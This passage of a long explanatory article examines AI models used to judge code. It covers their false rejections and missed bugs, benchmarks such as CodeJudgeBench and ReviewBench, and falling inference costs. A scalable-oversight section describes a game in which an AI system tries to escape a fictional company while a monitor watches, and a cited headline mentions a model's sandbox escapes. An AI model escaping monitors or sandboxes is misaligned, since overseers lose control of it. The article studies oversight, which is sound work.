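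No test can settle a dispute if the specification does not define what should happen. Passing tests is also weak evidence that other developers will be able to maintain the code. And some bugs depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as two users saving the same record within a few milliseconds of each other. In these cases, the judge has to rely on reading the code and can make the same errors it makes without running it.

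A judge can at least avoid presenting a guess as a finding. Le, Jang and colleagues have FALCON report "no evidence" when none of its attacks gives a usable result, instead of calling the program secure. A code judge could similarly reject a program only when it has a failing input, and pass its other complaints to a person as questions. This would prevent many false rejections, but a judge that correctly spots a rare timing bug and cannot reproduce it would have to leave the decision to somebody who may not believe the bug is real.

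## Do more capable judges make fewer of these errors?

Newer judges are much better at telling correct programs from buggy ones, especially if they reason at length before they answer. But in the experiments by Moon and colleagues, comments and variable names swayed larger models about as easily as smaller ones.

### Picking the correct program out of two

The researchers behind *CodeJudgeBench* compared 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The problems came from programming-contest sites, which had published them between May 2023 and April 2025. Leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers. The benchmark covers three tasks, and the judges could not run any code:

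- **Code generation** (2,103 pairs): the judge chose between two programs for the same problem.
- **Code repair** (2,409 pairs): the judge also saw a faulty program and its error message, and chose between two repairs.
- **Test generation** (840 pairs): the judge chose between two test cases, each an input with its expected output.

The prompt for general-purpose judges required them to write their own answer first and did not allow ties. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows ten of the 26.

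| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Opus | reasoning | 76% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | trained to judge | 59% | 59% | 49% |
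| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught-70B | trained to judge | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general | 53% | 58% | 53% |

Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, beat two specially trained 70-billion-parameter judges by about 12 to 14 points on programs and repairs. Its lead was much smaller on test cases, where all three scored close to chance. Special training did not help reasoning models much either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained to judge, averaged 63% over the three tasks, compared with 72% for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The researchers suspect that RM-R1-32B's training data contained too little code.

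Prompting a judge to work through the problem does not seem to be enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had to write its own answer before choosing, and its accuracy on programs was barely above chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, was right on 99% of the easy code-generation pairs and 62% of the hard ones. The second figure is low partly because the researchers called a pair hard if many of the top judges got it wrong.

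Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly for 90% of the pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Twelve judges showed the same difference on average (79% and 62%), so the gap was not just due to Gemini missing its own mistakes. The two sets also covered different problems. Each pair needs one correct and one wrong attempt by the same model, so a stronger model's pairs tend to come from harder problems. On JudgeBench, an older benchmark with answers from weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect.

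Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better on programs when the correct answer came first and on repairs when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least affected by the order.

### Choosing is easier than certifying

A judge choosing between two programs can assume that one is correct and focus on where they differ. To decide whether a single program is correct, it has to consider everything the program does and set a limit on how much uncertainty to accept.

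The two formats can be compared with a little arithmetic. Suppose a judge gives a separate yes/no verdict on each program in a pair, and a coin decides whenever the two verdicts are the same. The share of pairs it gets right is then:

(recognition rate + detection rate) / 2

A judge's balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which it accepts correct programs and rejects incorrect ones. For the judge in the first section, with rates of 70% and 80%, this is 75%. It would also pick the correct program from a pair 75% of the time if it judged each program separately and guessed when both got the same verdict. If it saw both programs together, it could probably do better, because it could pick the less doubtful of two programs that it would have accepted separately. An accuracy of 82% on pairs therefore does not mean a balanced accuracy of 82% on single programs. Accuracy on pairs also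 doesn't show which error is more common, since rates of 95% and 55% average 75% regardless of which rate is higher.

In *CodeJudgeBench*, ten open models scored each program in a pair from 1 to 5, and the program with the higher score counted as the judge's choice. About half of the pairs were tied.

| Judge | Correct program marked higher | Wrong program marked higher | Tie | Accuracy with ties split evenly | Accuracy when choosing directly |
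|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% | 8% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 64% | 75% |

When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different marks, it was right 86% of the time. Much of its lost accuracy came from the coarse scale, so a finer score, such as one based on the probability of YES, might recover some of it.

Choosing also gets harder with more candidates. In another test, each author model made five attempts at a problem, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42% when judging its own. A developer choosing among several candidates should expect results closer to these than to the figures for single pairs.

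### How far judging follows solving

A model's ability to solve problems is a fairly good guide to how well it judges answers to them. Zhou and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of 15 models as judges with the share of problems each model solved itself. Across all problems, the two rose together in a nearly straight line. The pattern changed when the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty, measured by how often the models' attempts succeeded.

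| Difficulty | Attempts that succeeded | Balanced accuracy as the judge's solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | levels off at about 65% in mathematics; flat in knowledge and language reasoning |
| Medium | 40% to 50% | rises almost linearly (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | rises steadily, then steeply once the judge solves about 90% |

A simple model accounts for the straight line. Suppose a judge has a balanced accuracy of 90% on problems it can solve and 55% on problems it can't. If it solves a share q of the problems, its overall balanced accuracy is about 0.55 + 0.35q. Raising q from 40% to 80% raises overall balanced accuracy from 69% to 83%.

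The same model also predicts an improvement on hard problems, but there was hardly any. One possible reason is that a well-argued wrong answer can still mislead a judge that could solve the problem on its own. *CodeJudgeBench* cites earlier work in which judges tended to repeat the mistakes in the answers they were assessing.

Paying for a better judge therefore helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers in mathematics, and the two were closest in usefulness on the easiest and hardest problems. Both recognised correct answers well on the easiest problems, where there was little to gain, and neither judged well on the hardest. At both extremes, filtering with either judge raised the share of correct answers by at most ten percentage points, so a cheap judge may match an expensive one because neither helps much.

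These problems did not involve code, and "hard" means hard for models that are now old. Current models solve many problems that those models could not, so they may find these easy or medium. The experiment does not show whether the flat stretch disappears with better models or moves to harder problems. In *CodeJudgeBench*, the researchers also warn that a model can be good at writing code without being good at judging it. Claude 4 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 4 Opus on all three of the benchmark's tasks.

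### Finding bugs in real software

Contest problems are short and state exactly what a program must do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test on established software, where the rules are often unwritten. A logic bug breaks one of these rules but seldom causes a crash or another failure that automatic tools would detect.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the benchmark has 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine are from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Anthropic's researchers gave a model the source code from before each fix. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions.

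Nine Claude models took this test as code-reviewing agents, and the table shows three of them. The newest of the nine, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

| Model | Bugs found, of 21 | Of the 9 that no model recalled | Of the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
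| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The last two columns matter because the models' training data may have included descriptions of older bugs. When the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later. No model recalled any of the nine bugs in the third column.

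Mythos 5.2 still found four more of those nine bugs than Opus 4.5 did. A difference that small could be chance, but Mythos 5.2 also found many more of the full 21. Memory may not fully explain why it did better on the other 12 than on those nine. Opus 4.5 also did better on them, even though it recalled none of the 21, so those 12 may simply be easier.

Finding bugs this way differs from judging a program by reading it. Every program in the benchmark had a known bug and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that suspected a fault everywhere could score well and still be useless as a judge, because it would reject all correct code. The task can also be much harder than giving a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug in 21 in this benchmark, where it had to find an input that exposed a fault in a large codebase. It caught nearly all the buggy HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's experiment,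 where it had to say NO to a short function.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes another bug-finding agent. It reads a Python module, infers properties that the module's functions should have, and writes and runs tests of them. For a compression library, one such property is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If a test finds a file that comes back altered, the bug is real, provided the agent inferred the right property.

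### Knowing which rule to check

Anthropic's researchers also tested what happens when a model knows the rule that the code breaks. They gave Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, either the source code alone or the source code and the rule. They tried four methods:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
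| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which runs a program on masses of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead down each path | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the code is supposed to guarantee. When the prompt stated the relevant rule, Mythos 5 could nearly always find the fault and an input that exposed it. With the rule, it found nine more bugs in code review, close to the ten-bug difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2. Part of the gain probably came from the rule narrowing the search, since a database engine has to obey many rules and the prompt included only one.

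*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a bug that a reviewer could easily miss. A function checks that an image's pixel format matches a colour space by comparing their colour models. If the models match, the number of colour channels normally matches too, and the memory operations that follow are safe. But the function also accepts a wildcard model without comparing anything, so a malicious file can get past the check with the wrong number of channels. A reviewer who knew that the channel counts must always match would have a reason to examine the wildcard.

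Asking the right question can have a similar effect. *The Bug That Shipped*, a Vagabond Research newsletter, describes a test in which five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in production, then reviewed it. They caught the critical problem 13% of the time, but 100% of the time when asked what could break. One program retried failed requests after one, two and four seconds. If a service fails, thousands of users may then retry at the same moments and overload it again. The models explained this when asked about 1,000 simultaneous users, though that question gives away much of the answer. Unless the specification mentions heavy traffic, a judge that rejects the program for this reason is adding a requirement.

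Smaller models can also recognise some serious bugs once someone has found the relevant code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test by AISLE, a security company, on code that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models tested found a memory bug in a function from the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied much more on a bug in OpenBSD, where Qwen3 32B rated the code robust. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none.

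*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tests models on nine bugs that Mythos had found. Several models could identify each bug when pointed to the right place. This result is partly due to selection, because the post includes only bugs that a strong model could identify this way.

A precise specification may help someone who uses a judge as much as a better model would, because the judge doesn't have to infer the rule. In the majority function from the first section, the words "or None if there is none" point to the one case that the function gets wrong.

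### Reviewing proposed changes

Code review tests for both kinds of error, because a reviewer should find bugs without raising false alarms. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's open benchmark for code review. The benchmark has 219 proposed changes from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, with a smaller share of tiny changes than GitHub users typically submit.

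To build a list of known issues, GitHub collected findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It merged duplicates and assessed the rest against a common set of criteria. As Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* explains, the main measures are these:

recall = known issues that the reviewer finds / all known issues

precision = comments that match a known issue / all comments

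The best set-up with one model found 61.3% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together, two of the strongest models of late 2026, raised this to 66.2%, which still left about a third of the critical bugs unreported.

GitHub has also tested its Copilot reviewer on real work. It tried the Lite and Balanced versions on 1.4 million proposed changes, and the Max version on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

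| Version | How it works | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | four reviewers vote on the findings | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | three reviewers, and another checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | eight reviewers from three models, and another checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 |

The Max version cost about 40 times as much as the Lite version and caught ten percentage points more of the issues, although the two reviewed different sets of changes. The Balanced version had the highest precision, but 25% of its comments in the live tests did not point to real issues.

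Some false alarms disappear when the reviewer sees more of the project. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. An additional reviewer opened another file and found that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot could drop the warning.

ReviewBench itself uses an AI judge to assess findings that are not on GitHub's list of known issues, since some of them may be real. A second set of precision and recall figures includes these extra findings. If half of a reviewer's extra findings are valid, and the judge accepts 90% of valid findings and 30% of invalid ones, it will report that 60% are valid. Using the same judge for every reviewer keeps the comparison consistent, but the judge may be more lenient towards some reviewers' findings than others'. GitHub compares systems mainly by recall on the known issues, so the judge's decisions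 on extra findings matter less. That recall may be too high, though, because it leaves out bugs that nobody found when GitHub made the list.

### Have false rejections fallen too?

You can't calculate how often a reviewer objects to correct code from its precision alone. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments on 100 changes, half of which have no faults, and 25 of the comments are wrong, so its precision is 75%. If each wrong comment is on a different faultless change, the reviewer has objected to half of the faultless changes. If all the wrong comments are on changes that also have real faults, it has not objected to any faultless changes.

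Anthropic's benchmark contains no correct programs, and *CodeJudgeBench* reports only whether the judge chose the right one of two, so neither can show whether false rejections have fallen along with missed bugs. The best evidence comes from the twelve judges in Mahmud's study of circuits, which differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. GPT-5.4 rejected about half as much correct code as the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected almost none. But rejection rates still varied widely among current models, so choosing a newer model doesn't guarantee few false rejections.

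Jin and Chen's two papers on ordinary programs do not show the same improvement. With the shortest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected slightly more of the correct HumanEval programs in the second paper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the first. But GPT-4o's rejection rate changed by more than 20 percentage points between the two papers, so this small difference is weak evidence of a real difference between the Claude models.

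AISLE's tests included one piece of safe code that looks dangerous because it seems to put a user's input straight into a database query, but a few lines later it discards the input. The Decoder reports that of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 clearly judged the code correctly, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were borderline. One example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but here many models reacted to a familiar pattern without following the input to the end.

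*Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by an engineer at the database company Materialize, reports that Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 in limited tests, but raised fewer false alarms. Opus 4.7 examined more of the surrounding code to check whether a bug could really occur, and used far more tokens to do so. If this holds more widely, newer models may avoid false rejections partly by doing more work to check each suspected bug.

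Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 possible vulnerabilities they reviewed from Mythos Preview, or 90.8%. The model had produced 23,019 candidates, and the firms probably did not receive a random sample, so that rate may not apply to the rest. The model also overstated the severity of 13 of 27 published vulnerabilities and understated that of one. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output is unknown. It adds that similar models which detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that had already been fixed.

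Anthropic could measure false alarms by having the same nine models review the fixed version of each program, which it already has for its grader. But the fixed programs might still contain other bugs. Help Net Security reports that the models found 316 bugs beyond the original 21 during the benchmark runs. Someone would therefore have to check each complaint about fixed code before counting it as a false alarm. For the count of 316, Anthropic used a language model to do the checking.

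## Will the problem shrink as models improve and become cheaper?

Newer models judge code better, but the best ones are expensive, and cost is a common reason for using a weaker judge. This obstacle may be temporary, because the price of a given level of ability falls every year. A judge that is too expensive for routine use today should soon be affordable, and almost anyone could then get its lower error rates by switching models, even if nobody invents a better way of judging code.

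In *WebCompass*, the web-programming benchmark from the first section, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.66 per judged task and agreed closely with people, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 and agreed much less. Anyone waiting for judging as good as Opus 4.5's at Haiku 4.5's price needs the price to fall by a factor of about 4.6.

### How fast do prices fall?

One of the highest recent estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about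 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a smaller fall in price, five- to tenfold a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers explain part of it. To remove those effects, they looked only at open models, whose weights anyone can download, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Better algorithms accounted for the remaining fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the figure as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

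Estimates of how fast the price per token is falling are lower still. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that list prices, adjusted for model ability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

The next table applies these rates to Opus 4.5's price. None of the studies measured the price of judging code, so the table's figures are only illustrations.

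| Estimate | Fall in one year | Cost of a verdict after one year | Time until a verdict costs $1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $0.36 | 7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | tenfold | $0.47 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | fivefold | $0.93 | 11 months |
| Better algorithms alone | 3.22-fold | $1.45 | 16 months |
| Zhu, per token | 40% | $2.80 | 3 years |
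| Du, mid-tier models, per token | 36% | $2.98 | 3 years 5 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the price of reaching a fixed score, which one cheap new model can lower sharply, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The faster estimates are probably a better fit for a developer who can switch to any adequate model. A developer who keeps the same judge saves very little, because the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. But a new judge has different error rates, so the developer has to measure them again after each switch.

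Prices also fall unevenly. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A fixed score may not mean a fixed level of ability either. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that anchor the index and found that results on six looked as if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six lowered the central estimates of the yearly fall from 40–59% to 29–32%. A small model that has memorised benchmark answers can reach the required score cheaply without being any better at judging unfamiliar code.

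Some of the fall in prices may not last. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their users.

### The price of a token and the price of a verdict

A judge's bill depends on how much it reads and writes as well as on the token price:

cost per verdict = price per token × tokens per verdict

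Judges generally do better when they reason first, so a developer who wants fewer errors may have to pay for more tokens. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and answers with one word. At $5 per million tokens, the verdict costs about one cent. If the judge also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the verdict costs about six cents. A 40% fall in the token price reduces that to 3.6 cents, still more than three times the original cost of the short verdict.

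The price of a fixed level of ability can fall while the best models become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting larger and reasoning at greater length.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which relays Epoch AI's findings, compares two models that both solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.2 used five million at low effort that December. But Epoch AI accepted that harder tasks often require more steps, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that progress relies on ever longer outputs. Judges should therefore need fewer tokens per verdict for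 code of fixed difficulty, but may need more if the code gets harder.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they could not show how any model's token use had changed. This result does not contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Zhu's task data included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

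Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled the longest task that AI can complete more than half the time within a set fraction of a human worker's cost, from a quarter down to one thirty-second. That length kept growing quickly even with tight limits, so higher bills for the best models have not stopped cheap models from improving.

### A fixed budget means a lag

The author model improves during the wait. By the time judging at Opus 4.5's level costs $1.02, a newer model will be writing the code, and its remaining bugs will probably be harder to find. A developer who always spends $1.02 per verdict will always have a judge that matches the best one from some time ago:

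lag in years = log(price of the best judge / budget) / log(yearly fall in price)

The last column of the table above gives this lag for each estimate. If prices fall tenfold per year, the lag is about eight months, and it stays constant only if the best judge always costs 4.6 times the budget. If the best judge's price tripled in a year, the low end of the rise that Gundlach and colleagues report, the lag would grow to about 14 months. Cheaper models would still give the developer a better judge each year, but that judge would fall further behind the best author models.

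Whether that matters depends on the code. The next table uses invented figures to show what could happen to 1,000 programs in several cases, starting with the judge from the first section.

| Case | Correct programs | Recognition rate | Detection rate | False rejections | Missed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 70% | 80% | 240 | 40 |
| Better judge, same code | 800 | 90% | 95% | 80 | 10 |
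| Better judge and author, same tasks | 950 | 90% | 80% | 95 | 10 |
| Better judge and author, harder tasks | 800 | 70% | 80% | 240 | 40 |
| Judge as strong as the author, shares 10% of its mistakes | 800 | 90% | 90% | 80 | 20 |
| Judge as strong as the author, shares 50% of its mistakes | 800 | 90% | 50% | 80 | 100 |

### Code of fixed difficulty

If judges improve while checking the same kind of code, such as student exercises or simple database queries, they should reject less correct code and miss fewer subtle bugs. Eventually most of the remaining errors would come from ambiguous specifications and faulty tests, which a better judge can't fix.

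The model writing the code would probably improve too, even if the tasks stayed the same. In the third row, the judge is better but the bugs are subtler, so the detection rate is still 80%. Missed bugs fall from 40 to 10 anyway, because only 50 programs are buggy. The detection rate would have to drop to 20% before 40 bugs got through again.

A developer would see fewer rejections but would have even less reason to trust each one. Of the 135 programs the judge would reject, 95, or 70%, would be correct, compared with 60% today.

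The result depends on tasks not getting harder. If developers give better models harder work, the share of correct programs may stay at 80%, and a judge that improves at the same pace as the author may make as many errors as before. The fourth row shows this case.

### A judge that stays a few months behind

An affordable judge might lag behind the best models by roughly as much as open models do. Mozilla estimated that gap at 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, this agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

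Other measurements give different lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. By that measure, the lag in early December 2026 was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

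These figures are for the best open models, which can be too large for most companies to run themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for it uses at least 64 processors. Smaller open models are further behind. The best open model trailed the leader by only a few points on one index, but Tom's Hardware reports a gap on that index of 10 points for the best open model that fits on one server and 23 points for the best that fits on one graphics processor. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI put the lag for models that run on a consumer graphics card at a year or less. A company that runs a small judge on its own machines can therefore expect a lag of more than four months.

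A constant lag also does not guarantee a constant gap in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models that are 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57% as long. If closed models started doubling every three months, the same lag would reduce that to 36%. In Mozilla's figures, however, the lag is shrinking, because the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

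All these lags concern how well models solve problems or carry out tasks. The lag in judging code could be longer or shorter.

### Does judging improve as fast as writing?

Even if the gap in general ability between judges and code authors stays constant, judges could become less effective if extra ability helps authors more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by treating scalable oversight, the use of weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get something past it.

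Each model has one score as an overseer, G, and another as an opponent, H. Both use the Elo scale from chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then relate these scores to general ability, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The score is flat while models are too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches a ceiling. They checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 first wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and greater ability no longer helped once they had found the winning strategy.

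Code of fixed difficulty may have a similar ceiling. Once a judge can find every bug that a short function could contain, it no longer matters how much more capable the code's author is than the judge.

Below the ceiling, the result depends on how steeply each score rises. Suppose the author is 40 points ahead today, which gives the judge a 44% chance. If the author gains 240 points over two years and the judge gains 120, the author's lead grows to 160 points and the judge's chance falls to 28%. If the judge gains 240 and the author gains 120, the judge moves 80 points ahead and its chance rises to 61%. A lagging judge can therefore get better or worse at catching the author's mistakes, even if the lag stays the same.

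In three of the games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third decides who is right. The judge's score rose with ability on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the debaters' scores stayed constant. On another set of questions, both were mostly flat.
- In Mafia, a party game, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy. Both scores rose, but the villagers' rose faster.
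- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while another monitors it. The monitor's score rose and the escaping system's was mostly constant.

This is encouraging, but a large gap was still hard to overcome. When the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5% in Mafia and 9.4% in Wargames. In Debate it was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In each game, the chance generally fell as the gap grew.

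These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in ability between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of two steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, the whole chain works only 64% of the time.

Ordinary code review differs from these games because the model writing the code is usually not trying to deceive the judge. The games also produce only a winner, so they can't show whether a weaker overseer mostly raises false alarms or misses real problems. The broad prediction that oversight gets harder as the gap grows fits *Variation in Verification*, in which judges caught fewer mistakes by stronger models. But that prediction leaves open whether judging code improves faster or more slowly than writing it.

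### A judge as strong as the author

A developer could avoid the lag by paying for a judge as strong as the author. Such a judge should make fewer false rejections, because it can solve more of the problems itself. It may still miss the author's bugs if it makes the same mistakes. For example, if both models read "at least" as "more than", the judge will accept the author's wrong program and may reject a correct one from somebody else.

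The last two rows of the earlier table assume a stronger judge that catches every bug except those it would have made itself. If it shares 10% of the author's mistakes, it misses 20 bugs. If it shares 20%, it misses as many as today's weaker judge, and if it shares half, it misses 100.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether better models make more similar mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two good models agree often just by being right. They therefore subtract the agreement to expect by chance:

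similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

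Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The scores count both right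 and wrong answers that the judges accepted, so they do not show how much of the advantage came from accepting mistakes.

Wrong answer keys could produce a similar trend, because good models give the same answer when the key is wrong. If 5% of the keys are wrong, each question has ten options, and the models' real mistakes are independent, two models that know 60% of the answers would have a similarity of about 0.05. For two models that know 95%, it would be about 0.47. The best models were still far from perfect on these questions, so wrong keys probably explain little of the result, but they would matter much more in a repeat of the experiment with today's models.

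How far the result applies to code is also uncertain. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a program can be wrong in many more ways, so two models should make the same mistake less often. But a judge can miss a bug that it would not have written, and the judges in *Beyond Consensus* often missed the same errors in feedback on students' programs.

A judge whose mistakes differ from the author's can be useful even if it isn't especially strong. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the small models that labelled their training data. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar. The small models had already been trained on each task and were more accurate than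 the larger ones were before this training, so the experiment does not show that a weaker judge can improve a stronger author. It does suggest that developers should consider how a judge's mistakes differ from the author's, as well as how accurate the judge is.

### What researchers expect

Among researchers who measure prices, Zhu warns against forecasting from the rate of price change in 2025 and 2026, and Roodman and Bye leave open whether prices will keep falling. Engels and colleagues consider the Debate results promising for oversight, because a model that specialises in judging might remain effective against a very persuasive opponent. Goel and colleagues are more worried, because they expect judges to favour similar models more strongly and panels of judges to become less independent if models' mistakes keep becoming more similar.

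The problem is most likely to shrink for routine code. A function that adds up invoices can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and a cheap judge may eventually recognise all of them. Better code-writing models would also help because they would write fewer bugs. Slower price falls would delay this improvement but not prevent it.

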